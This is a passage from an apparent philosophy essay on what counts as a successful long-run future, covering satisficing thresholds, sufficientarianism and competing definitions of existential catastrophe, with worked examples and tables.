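Unlike a maximal standard, the extinction baseline is too easy to meet. It counts nearly every future in which people survive as a success, so it barely distinguishes between them. Today's world may not be a demanding standard either. If the suffering of farmed animals outweighs the gains in human wellbeing, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may, a future could be better than the present and still be worse than extinction.

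In his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, Bostrom uses an absolute standard. He judges a launch by how many years of life, adjusted for quality in some models, it would add for people alive today. He calls his figure of 1,400 years conservative because copying minds into computers might allow far longer lives, but he doesn't treat a life of 1,400 years as a disappointment by comparison.

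In his model, the acceptable risk depends on the gain over the baseline. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, with no change in quality, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone would fall from about 97% to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Bostrom also argues that people tend to picture the wrong baseline. Critics have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is perfectly safe. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, because about 170,000 people already die every day and other new technologies bring dangers of their own. Given the actual prospects of people now alive, launching superintelligence would trade some risks for others rather than simply add a risk.

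Bostrom doesn't claim this baseline is right for every purpose. In the discussion that followed, he said he wouldn't argue that looking only at existing people is the correct stance, though it might be one part of a more complex view.

The best answer to "why that baseline?" is that different baselines suit different questions. Extinction is the right comparison for asking whether it was good that humanity survived, and today's world is the right one for asking whether things have improved. The choice hardly matters for common-sense utopia, which passes on all of them, but it matters a great deal for mediocre futures. If everyone in the far future lived as the world's poorest people do now, that future might be better than extinction, but it would fall below a baseline set at a decent life.

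### A planet of good lives or a galaxy of them

Under the absolute standard, common-sense utopia can be a success and we can still have reason to want more. People who think each extra happy life makes the future better can say that a flourishing galaxy is far better than a flourishing planet, and that both are successes. Similarly, a surgeon who saves nine hundred patients does more good than one who saves eight hundred, but nobody would call the second surgeon's career a failure.

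Some versions of the standard give little reason to want a future that spans the galaxy. Meijers and Wolters suspect that, on Scheffler's view, it doesn't matter how many people there are as long as they flourish. In his discussion thread, Moorhouse describes a similar outlook, in which people call the future great if their own "neck of the woods" is as they want it and nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. He thinks views like this may be less tenable than they first appear, but not hopeless.

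Someone with such a view could still want people to settle other star systems, because a civilisation spread across several is harder to destroy. That is a reason to settle a few systems, but probably not 20 billion galaxies.

Defenders of the absolute standard have to decide whether the number of happy people matters. If it doesn't, a whole galaxy of happy people is no better than one planet of them, which is hard to believe. If it does, and value grows in proportion to the number of lives, common-sense utopia misses out on almost all the good that was possible. They can call that regrettable rather than a failure, but they will still rank futures exactly as someone with the same values would who judges each future as a fraction of the best possible one.

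The remaining disagreement is clearest when the larger future would have required no sacrifice. Suppose the people of common-sense utopia could settle the galaxy safely but never get round to it. A defender of the absolute standard who thinks numbers matter can say that they made a terrible choice but their society is still a success, much as a rich person can have a good life and still deserve criticism for never helping anyone. Under the fractional standard, the society has failed, and it would have failed just as badly if its people had tried everything they could to settle the galaxy and not succeeded.

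## The case for a "good enough" threshold

A society that lives wonderfully around one star and never settles the galaxy might strike many people as good enough. People judge a lot of ordinary things this way. If a bridge safely carries everything that crosses it, people don't call it a failure because the engineers could have made it ten times stronger. Under the threshold standard, a future succeeds if it meets the threshold, and exceeding it by a wide margin doesn't make the future more of a success.

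The hard part of defending a "good enough" threshold is explaining why there should be one at all and where to set it. The idea of settling for good enough comes from research on how people make decisions, where it had little to do with ethics.

### Stopping the search

In the 1950s, economists usually assumed that a rational person knows the available options, can rank all the outcomes and works out which option is best. Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they instead take the first option they find that reaches their aspiration level, the line between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. This became known as satisficing.

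In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. A critic might object that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon answered that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. And if each extra dollar matters less than the one before, sorting prices into acceptable and unacceptable may be accurate enough.

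Satisficing can save a huge amount of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he examined fewer than 100 variations in each of the two positions he tried.

He also worked out how a well-informed seller should set the acceptance price. On any given day, it should equal the average price the seller can expect by waiting. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. On the last day they must take whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on the second day they should refuse anything lower than that. Half of the second day's offers will clear this bar, at an average of $17,500. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect

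½ × $17,500 + ½ × $15,000 = $16,250,

which is the right acceptance price for the first day.

This threshold is only a way to get as much money as possible, and it would rise if better offers became likely. In *Willpower Satisficing*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell describes the economists' kind of satisficing as, in effect, a means to maximising.

Satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough, can be a very good way to make decisions. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than 60 years of research and found that it typically does worse than optimising under risk, roughly where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they don't. Part of its appeal, as Simon explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), is that people who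 accept a good enough answer can keep more of the real world in their model, whereas people who insist on the optimum usually have to simplify the problem until they can compute it.

The long-run future is extremely uncertain, so people planning for it may do better to look for a good enough plan than to try to calculate the best one. But this is advice about how to choose, and a sensible choice can still turn out worse than the best available option. If a seller sensibly accepts $16,000 when the next buyer would have paid $25,000, the seller has still missed out on $9,000.

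Simon thought that aspiration levels tend to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and fall when they don't. This makes them an awkward standard for judging common-sense utopia. That future would exceed almost any reasonable aspiration people have today, but its inhabitants, who find it easy to live wonderfully, might come to regard one star system as unsatisfactory.

### Turning down something better

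Now suppose both buyers make their offers at the same time, one for $16,000 and the other for $25,000. The seller can't justify taking the lower offer as a way to avoid more searching. Anyone who still thinks it reasonable to take it must believe that a good enough option is acceptable even when a better one is just as easy to get.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended the idea of a "good enough" threshold in 1984. According to Chappell, he held the radical view that a person can rationally choose a worse option for no particular reason. Under satisficing consequentialism, which applies this view to ethics, an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have had better ones.

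A "good enough" threshold appeals mainly because it makes morality less demanding. If only the act with the best consequences is right, nearly everyone acts wrongly nearly all the time, which most people don't believe. *Satisficing*, a short reference entry on the idea, notes that common sense treats giving away fifty percent as better than giving away five percent, but doesn't require it. Alastair Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, discusses a doctor who could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a remote village. A satisficer can say that the doctor may stay at home. If he could save the villagers just by posting a box of tablets, the satisficer can set the threshold higher and require him to do it.

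However, *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (Bradley, 2006) examines several versions of the threshold view and argues that all of them permit people to bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose a hospital counts it as good enough if 900 of 1,000 patients recover. A treatment already under way would cure all 1,000, but a nurse with nothing to gain turns off some of the machines, and only 900 recover. Under the hospital's threshold, the nurse has done nothing wrong, because 900 recoveries are good enough.

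The same thing can happen with futures. Imagine that the people of common-sense utopia have built automated ships that will fill the galaxy with flourishing societies, with no further sacrifice or risk for anyone. The night before the launch, an official cancels it on a whim. The result is still common-sense utopia, which is above the threshold, so by that standard the official acted permissibly. This won't trouble people who think extra happy lives add nothing. But many people want a threshold because they agree that the settled galaxy would be far better, yet don't want to call the single star system a failure. They need another reason to condemn the official.

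### Limiting the effort instead of the outcome

Satisficers have tried to avoid this by permitting worse outcomes only when the best one would require a personal sacrifice. Bradley considered versions of this reply and thought they failed too. Chappell's repair is probably the best. In his view, people must always do as much good as they can within a limit on how much effort, measured in willpower, they can be required to make. He calls this limit an effort ceiling. An act is permissible if every alternative that does more good would take more effort than both the ceiling and the act itself.

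Suppose the ceiling is 10 units of effort and someone has four options:

| Option | Effort | Lives saved | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | No, because donating is under the ceiling and saves more |
| Donate | 8 | 50 | Yes |
| Volunteer abroad | 30 | 80 | Yes, and more than morality requires |
| Volunteer abroad on a badly run project | 30 | 60 | No, because the other project saves more for the same effort |

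The nurse and the official are now both in the wrong, because doing nothing would have taken no effort and led to a better outcome.

Chappell argues that effort is a better measure than cost. In one of his cases, a person could save many lives by donating part of their savings but has never seriously considered doing so. In another, the person has set up the same donation while sleepwalking and has got used to the idea by dreaming about it, so they only need to leave it in place. The financial cost is the same, but the first demand seems much harder to meet. Exercise can also be a struggle for someone who benefits from it overall, so a demand can be hard without being costly.

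A fixed ceiling on effort would have the odd result that someone could permissibly stop at 10 units when an eleventh would save ten thousand more people. Chappell therefore lets the ceiling vary with the circumstances, so that it's never permissible to do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. He sets it by asking what a competent and fully informed person with adequate moral concern might do. He also thinks people ought to do what is best in another sense of "ought", which concerns what they have most reason to do.

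On this view, the verdict on common-sense utopia depends on what its people could have done. If they could settle the galaxy safely and easily but never get round to it, they act wrongly. If they try as hard as anyone could ask and don't succeed, they have done nothing wrong. That matches how most people would judge them. (It isn't obvious what an effort ceiling means for a whole civilisation, since the willpower involved belongs to billions of different people.)

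But Chappell saves satisficing by dropping the idea that some level of value is good enough. His ceiling helps us judge whether people are at fault, while the threshold standard is meant for judging whether a future is a success. A future can lose a great deal of value without anyone being at fault.

### Whether the line matters

Norcross would drop the threshold altogether. He defends scalar consequentialism, the view that one act can be better than another by some amount, but that there is no further fact about which acts are right, wrong or required.

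He starts with a rule that wealthy people must give 10% of their income to charity. If giving 9% is wrong and giving 10% is right, then the step from 9% to 10% should matter much more than the step from 11% to 12%. But an extra $5,000 is worth the same to the people who need it, whichever donor it comes from.

If crossing the threshold matters in itself, it must sometimes outweigh a difference in the good done. Norcross supposes that the threshold is giving $10,000. Smith is deciding whether to give $10,000 or $9,000, and Jones whether to give $9,000 or $7,999. Only Smith's choice determines whether he reaches the threshold. But persuading Jones to give the larger amount would raise $1,001, while persuading Smith would raise only $1,000, so no utilitarian would think it more important to persuade Smith.

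In another of his examples, two powerful gods, Bart and Lisa, are each about to flip a coin to choose between two worlds, and you have time to persuade only one of them to choose the better world instead. Bart's options are a very slightly bad world, with a value of −1, and a very slightly good one, with a value of +1. Lisa's are worth +1 and +1 billion. Only Bart is choosing between a bad world and a good one, but it is clearly more important to talk to Lisa.

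Norcross thinks there is a natural line between good and bad worlds. A world is good if its inhabitants' experiences, added together, are better than no experience at all. But he argues that even a natural line can have little importance, and the example works just as well if +1 is the level someone has chosen as good enough. Someone who wants as many futures as possible to be successes would talk to Bart. This would give up about half a billion units of expected value, since Lisa's coin has an even chance of landing on the better world anyway.

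Lawlor (2009) replied that Norcross can't justify his claim that every choice of threshold is arbitrary, and that there is nothing wrong in principle with deriving a sharp category from something that comes in degrees. This seems right, since temperature comes in degrees but ice melts at a particular temperature. Lawlor also thinks the argument about significance shows only that consequentialists don't care what is permissible, which leaves open whether there are facts about it.

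Perhaps there is a level above which civilisations tend to keep improving and below which they tend to stagnate or collapse. That may be the most promising candidate for a real threshold. It would be well worth aiming for, which may be part of the appeal of Bostrom's advice to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome". But reaching it would matter because of the improvement that tends to follow, so it wouldn't make a common-sense utopia a success if that society stayed as it was forever.

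A threshold can also be useful even if it doesn't mark a fundamental moral difference. In *Morality by degrees* (2020), Norcross accepts that talk of right and wrong may have practical benefits, since many people find simple commands easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. A group working on the long-run future might likewise adopt a definition of success because people work better with a target.

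On the scalar view, common-sense utopia is far better than today's world and worse than a flourishing galaxy, by an amount that depends on how value grows with resources. Those differences are all that matters morally in comparing the futures. Whether common-sense utopia counts as a failure then depends only on where we draw the line, as does whether someone 180 centimetres tall counts as tall.

### When everyone has enough

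Sufficientarians apply the threshold to each person's life instead of to total value. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea in a 1987 article about money, arguing that economic equality doesn't matter in itself, but whether each person has enough does. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that having enough means meeting a standard of reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances but doesn't depend on what others have. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *On Inequality*, a review of Frankfurt's later book, describes the standard as a life that a person could reasonably regard as satisfying.

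Roger Crisp (2003) based the threshold on compassion. In his view, people whose lives are bad enough to warrant compassion get absolute priority over everyone else, and above that point nobody has priority. He suggested that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone.

This kind of threshold is easier to defend than one for the total. Going without enough food or freedom is a distinct kind of misfortune, and someone who suffers it has a complaint that a millionaire who could be slightly richer doesn't. Common-sense utopia also does well by this standard, because practically everyone in it has enough. The only likely exceptions are people whose greatest ambition is to live in another galaxy, and most of them could probably still find life satisfying.

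It is less clear what sufficientarians should say about benefits above the threshold. Some might hold that once everyone has enough, further benefits still make the world better, but it no longer matters who gets them. They can agree that a flourishing galaxy would be much better than common-sense utopia. Others might hold that benefits above the threshold don't matter at all. This implies that making everyone in common-sense utopia twice as happy, with no downside, wouldn't improve it, which is very hard to believe.

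Both groups also need to account for population size. "Everyone has enough" is trivially true of a world with no people, so extinction would count as a success unless they add that somebody has to exist. With large populations, the standard becomes too easy to fail. Compare common-sense utopia in one star system with a hundred billion systems that are all just as happy, except that one person in one of them falls slightly short of enough. If success requires everyone to have enough, the larger civilization fails even though the smaller one succeeds. A sufficientarian could allow a small proportion of people to fall short, but would then have to choose the proportion and accept that some people's hardship doesn't affect whether a future counts as a success.

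None of this is a serious problem for Frankfurt, who was writing about how to distribute money among people who already exist. His doctrine gives good reason to think that nobody in common-sense utopia is badly treated, but he didn't design it to compare a future on one planet with a future that spans a galaxy.

### Fixed lines and moving lines

A threshold can be a fixed amount or a share of the best available. In a note, Chappell credits this distinction to Hurka (1990), who called the two kinds absolute and comparative satisficing. "Everyone lives well for a million years" is an absolute threshold. "At least half the value of a best feasible future" is a relative one. (This is MacAskill and Moorhouse's line for a mostly-great future.)

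Common-sense utopia easily meets most absolute thresholds anyone would propose. Whether it meets a relative threshold, set as a share of the best possible future's value, depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows linearly, common-sense utopia falls short of a 50% threshold by a factor of more than a billion billion, and lowering the threshold to 1% would hardly help, but if value is bounded, it can pass comfortably.

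So relative thresholds have the same problems as the fractional standard. Someone who uses one still has to estimate the best feasible future and compare other futures with it, and the verdict on a future can change even if the future itself stays the same. On a linear view, for example, a civilisation that has settled every galaxy its slow ships can reach would go from failing the 50% test to passing it if engineers proved that faster ships are impossible.

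A relative threshold can also be too lenient. Suppose an unstoppable asteroid will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and the best possible outcome is fifty more years of ordinary life. If people get forty-nine, they have had 98% of what was possible. They may have done very well in the circumstances, but few would call that future a success for humanity. An absolute threshold avoids this problem, but whoever sets it has to defend a particular amount, and anything achieved beyond that amount doesn't count.

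Some scales combine the two kinds. In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published one with seven categories. Several categories refer to the reachable universe, which is roughly the affectable universe minus any part that an alien civilisation defends.

| Category | What a future needs to qualify | Type of line |
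|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | "At least 95% of the future's potential value is realized" | Share of the maximum |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | Concrete benchmark |
| Pretty Good | Worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Concrete benchmark |
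| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | Fixed zero |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience | Fixed zero |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia | Fixed zero |
| Strong Dystopia | "About as bad as physically possible" | The worst possible |

Only the top line is explicitly a share of the maximum, but the benchmarks for Weak Utopia and Pretty Good also depend partly on what is achievable. Each is set by a reachable universe filled with lives of a fixed quality, so the amount of value needed to qualify grows with the resources available.

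How common-sense utopia ranks depends heavily on whether we take a linear or a bounded view of value. Its people are much happier than a fairly happy person in 2022, but they live around only one of about 10²² stars. On a linear view, that makes it far worse than Pretty Good. It belongs in Conscious Meh, or in Unconscious Meh if a hundred billion people count as "little" experience for a whole universe. On a bounded view where it scores 0.8, it still misses Strong Utopia but could well be Pretty Good, because filling the other stars with fairly happy people might add very little value.

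## How much lost potential makes an existential catastrophe

Writers on the long-run future usually apply a version of the threshold standard on which a future succeeds if it avoids existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or something about as bad for humanity's prospects. An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Whether common-sense utopia passes depends on how much potential humanity can lose before the loss counts as an existential catastrophe.

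The simplest definition covers only extinction, but even this needs qualifying. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably die out because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, so only premature extinction should count. The end of *Homo sapiens* also needn't be a disaster if people evolve into another species or are replaced by other beings who are just as intelligent and sentient.

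Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, show why defining an existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow. In their Example A, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Most of the damage happened when the regime took over, and after that it was only a matter of time before something killed everyone. Yet if only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption.

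### Flawed realisation

Bostrom's definition, from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), puts the catastrophe at the takeover. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or else to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He divides the possible catastrophes into four classes:

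- Human extinction: people die out before reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach technological maturity, perhaps because progress levels off.
- Flawed realisation: civilisation reaches technological maturity but attains only a small fraction of the value it could have.
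- Subsequent ruination: civilisation reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them.

A flawed realisation can be pleasant to live in. Common-sense utopia has advancing science, so it could reach technological maturity while still staying around one star. On a linear view, it would then be an existential catastrophe because it would achieve only a tiny share of the possible value, but on a bounded view that gives it a score of 0.8, it wouldn't be one.

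So Bostrom in effect applies the fractional standard, with a cut-off he doesn't quantify, to futures in which people survive and their technology matures. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* argues that stagnation and flawed realisation could both happen so slowly that nobody recognises them as catastrophes.

### A dictatorship with a slight chance of escape

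In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a totalitarian regime again takes over the world, but this time people have a slight chance of escaping. If that isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event that people want to avoid. But if it is one, people could escape and recover from an existential catastrophe, which by definition destroys their potential permanently.

They object that potential isn't binary, since the takeover greatly reduces it without eliminating it. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

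Suppose that before the takeover, humanity has a 50% chance of a best feasible future, worth 1, and otherwise ends up with nothing. The expected value is 0.5. The regime itself is worth nothing, but there is a 1% chance that people will escape and get their old prospects back, so the expected value falls by 99%, to 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If the regime later closes the escape route, people lose the remaining 0.005. On this definition, they have suffered two existential catastrophes, because each event destroyed most of the expected value remaining at the time.

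Measuring losses as a share of what is left solves the puzzle about permanence, but it has the awkward consequence that fairly small losses in an already ruined world can count as existential catastrophes. When the escape route closes, people lose exactly as much expected value as a free world would if its expected value fell from 0.5 to 0.495. That would be only 1% of the free world's expected value, and hardly anyone would call it an existential catastrophe.

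### What Ord leaves open

Five years later, Ord (2020) returned to the idea of potential in *The precipice*, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He explains that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These could be futures with no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he described a ruined planet on which people could only ever be foragers.

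Ord deliberately leaves the amount of loss vague. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he adds only that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The second condition is stricter than the first. If people lost 60% of their potential, the greater part would be gone, but the remaining 40% would hardly be "very little". Since Ord requires both, his threshold must be well above half. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" into the definition and put smaller lasting losses in a separate category.

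He also chooses not to say exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. This lets people with different moral views use the same definition, but it also means they can disagree about whether a happy civilisation on one planet has lost anything.

Ord thinks that permanently locking in the present state of the world, for example by irrevocably giving up further technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds that state. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer at the time but may lose a great deal later. The comparison shows that a catastrophe needn't cause suffering when it happens. It is less helpful for judging common-sense utopia, because the child grows up to have a worse life, whereas people in common-sense utopia have wonderful lives.

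Common-sense utopia might not involve any lock-in either. If its people could settle the galaxy at any time but never did, they would keep their potential for billions of years without using it, and nothing would destroy it until the stars burned out. Convergence Analysis distinguishes keeping one's potential but never using it well from an existential catastrophe. On this view, a future can achieve almost none of the possible value without an existential catastrophe.

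### Judging an event before or after the fact

Greaves asks whether an event's status should depend on what actually follows from it or on what people could expect when it happened.

On the first approach, an existential catastrophe causes humanity's future to lose a large fraction of its value. Greaves defines that value as what people would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Under this definition, nobody living through a takeover can be certain that it is an existential catastrophe, since the regime might still fall. A kind act could also be an existential catastrophe. Helping someone across the road slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, so it could lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the kind act a catastrophe but doesn't think this refutes the definition, because nobody could have foreseen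 the effect and the possibility gives no reason to stop helping people across roads.

On the second approach, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if extinct now]).

The left side is the expected value that C destroys, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would destroy. Greaves suggests 90% for the cut-off, α, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

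Greaves interprets "if C" using a method called counterfactual imaging, which means asking what C would cause and ignoring what it would merely reveal. Otherwise, learning bad news could count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, while most people still hope to overthrow it. If they find out the truth, their estimate of the future's value will collapse, but the discovery isn't an existential catastrophe because it doesn't cause the lock-in.

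The formula also works only if extinction would be very bad, as Greaves assumes. Someone who expects the future to be worse than extinction needs a different benchmark. Suppose they give the future an expected value of −0.2 and set α at 50%. The right side is then 0.5 × (−0.2 − 0) = −0.1. An event that changes nothing destroys zero expected value, which is greater than −0.1, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Immediate extinction doesn't count, because it raises the expected value from −0.2 to zero.

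Greaves considers three ways to define "potential" precisely. If it is the value of the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape destroys none of it, because the best future is still possible. If it is the expected value assuming humanity acts as well as it can, the definition leaves out many of the cases that worry people, such as a permanent dictatorship, which is frightening because nobody expects it to act well. If it is just expected value, the separate term is unnecessary.

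She concludes that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value. In the version she prefers, an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Requiring the loss to be permanent excludes unrealistic cases, such as a sadist who creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century before the world returns to normal.

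### Missing out on something much better

An event can also multiply the expected value of the future instead of destroying most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", from Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Escaping from the regime in Example B would be a eucatastrophe, and the origin of life probably was one. Greaves mentions the successful settlement of space as a possible future example.

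Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom compares our situation with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so on his definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to talk about events than non-events. It seems odd, for example, to say that a catastrophe went on for billions of years on a planet where life might have begun but never did. Greaves similarly suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event but never founding one isn't, although something that made settlement much less likely could be one.

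Whether a loss of potential counts as an existential catastrophe depends partly on how the term is defined, but also on what people expect. Greaves describes a simple model in which one outcome is far better than a second, which is far better than extinction. Suppose that a future where people settle other galaxies is worth 1 and a future where they don't is worth 0.1.

| Chance of settlement | Expected value | If people settle | If people don't settle |
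|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | Rises to nine times as much | Falls by 8% |
| 50% | 0.55 | Rises by 82% | Falls by 82% |
| 99% | 0.991 | Rises by 1% | Falls by 90% |

Suppose two people agree completely about how good each future is, but one is almost sure that people will settle other galaxies and the other thinks it very unlikely. If people never do, the first will see a catastrophe and the second only a missed eucatastrophe.

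Definitions based on expected value are a poor way to judge whole futures. If everybody had always been certain that common-sense utopia was coming, its arrival would destroy no expected value, so it wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe under these definitions. The utopia's score under the fractional standard doesn't depend on what anyone expected.

### A treaty that harms nobody

Suppose that governments sign a permanent treaty allowing any one of them to veto missions to other galaxies. No one alive is worse off, but the chance that people will ever settle other galaxies falls from 20% to 10%. If they don't, they live in common-sense utopia. On a linear view, common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing next to the settled future, so the treaty cuts the expected value from about 0.2 to about 0.1. The definitions give different verdicts:

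- If only extinction counts, the treaty isn't an existential catastrophe, because everyone's descendants survive.
- On Bostrom's definition, it's unclear. The best possible future is still open, so in one sense the treaty destroys no potential. If potential includes how likely that future is, half of it has gone, and he doesn't say whether half is "drastic".
- For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, it is one if half counts as a large fraction.
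- For Ord, it probably isn't, because half is much more than "very little".
- On Greaves's after-the-fact definition, it depends on what would have happened otherwise. There is an 80% chance that people would never have gone anyway and a 10% chance that they go despite the treaty. In the remaining 10% of cases, the treaty costs them nearly everything and is an existential catastrophe.
- On the definition Greaves prefers, it isn't one if the cut-off is 90%. With a cut-off of 50%, it misses by a hair, because common-sense utopia is worth slightly more than nothing and the treaty makes it more likely.

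The moral view matters at least as much as the definition. On the bounded view that values common-sense utopia at 0.8, the expected value falls only from 0.84 to 0.82, or by about 2%, which is too little to count as a large fraction. If creating happy people adds no value, the treaty may cause no loss.

### Whether the definition needs a number

A definition can depend on a fraction without naming a cut-off, just as people use words such as "most" and "nearly all" without trouble. Greaves thinks the vagueness is desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is itself vague. It does no harm in the cases people usually worry about, such as extinction and inescapable dictatorship, because these destroy nearly all the expected value and so count whether the cut-off is 50% or 90%.

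The concept of existential catastrophe is hard to apply to intermediate losses. Bostrom acknowledged that it is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, argues that their value probably varies continuously. For example, a permanent dictator could want anything from the worst possible society to the best, and groups with different values might divide the resources of space between them.

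In one of the essay's cases, governments can form a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. But it would also be more authoritarian, which would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If civilisation would otherwise be worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it. The world government would therefore make humanity's prospects worse even though it removes an existential risk, but a 5% loss isn't an existential catastrophe on either of the cut-offs Greaves suggests.

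Moderate losses can also add up. If ten events in a row each destroy 20% of the remaining expected value, none comes close to a 50% cut-off, but together they leave only about 11%. Under that cut-off, the decline is an existential catastrophe only if we count it as one event rather than ten.

Forecasts have the greatest need for a numerical threshold of lost potential. Some people would call a loss of 10% an existential catastrophe, while others reserve the term for losses of about 90%. Two forecasters who both put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% may therefore expect very different futures.

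People choosing between plans don't need a cut-off, because they can compare the expected losses directly. As with Norcross's threshold for charitable giving, crossing the cut-off doesn't change how much value is at stake. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a cut-off only to pick out which decisions deserve a closer look. It recommends paying attention to any event where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

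Without a generous cut-off, though, people need much better measurements. They can misjudge the loss from a permanent dictatorship by twenty percentage points and still correctly decide whether it is an existential catastrophe, but an error anywhere near that size could mislead them when they weigh a 5% loss of value against a 1% risk of extinction.

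## Whether "a fraction of the maximum" can be measured

Anyone who says that a world government would reduce the future's value by 5% needs to know what counts as 100%, what counts as 0%, and how to compare the futures in between. All of this is difficult when measuring the whole history of a civilisation.

MacAskill and Moorhouse score a future by comparing it with gambles between a best feasible future and extinction. Independence, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern rules behind this method, lets people average the scores because it means they can swap a future for an equally good gamble inside a larger gamble. Together, the four rules determine the order of all gambles and the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but not the zero or the unit. *Utility Function*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes someone for whom the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60%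 as big as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. The numbers 0, 5 and 8 fit this person's preferences, and so do 100, 110 and 116. Both sets lead to the same choices, but because they place zero differently, chocolate is 1.6 times as good as vanilla on the first scale and only about 1.05 times as good on the second.

### Where to put zero

A commenter on *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations* recommends always comparing three outcomes. For a future F, that gives

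score of F = (v(F) − v(zero)) / (v(best) − v(zero)).

To express a future's value as a fraction of the maximum, we subtract the value of the outcome treated as zero from both that future's value and the best future's value, then divide the first result by the second. The fraction stays the same if we add the same amount to every value or multiply every value by the same positive number, but it can change if we treat a different outcome as zero. Suppose the worst outcome has a value of −1,000, extinction 0, a good future 10 and the best future 1,000. The good future reaches 1% of the maximum if extinction is treated as zero, and 50.5% if the worst outcome is.

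| Outcome | Value | Score measured from extinction | Score measured from the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | −1,000 | −100% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Good future | 10 | 1% | 50.5% |
| Best future | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Both scores for the good future are correct. It is exactly as good as a 1% chance of the best future and a 99% chance of extinction, or a 50.5% chance of the best future and a 49.5% chance of the worst, since 0.505 × 1,000 − 0.495 × 1,000 = 10. It therefore scores 1% if extinction is the zero point and 50.5% if the worst future is, which is just above the 50% line for a mostly-great future.

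The worst outcome makes a poor zero, because extinction then scores 50% if the worst future is as bad as the best is good. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse give an illustrative view on which the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. Extinction would then score 99.99%, and every future better than extinction would count as near-best, because the score would mostly reflect how bad things could have been.

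Extinction is a more natural choice for the zero point. It is the outcome people have in mind when they ask whether it is worth trying to survive, and it makes some calculations simpler. If there is an 80% chance of survival, and futures in which people survive score 0.1 on average, the overall average is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, because extinction adds nothing to the total.

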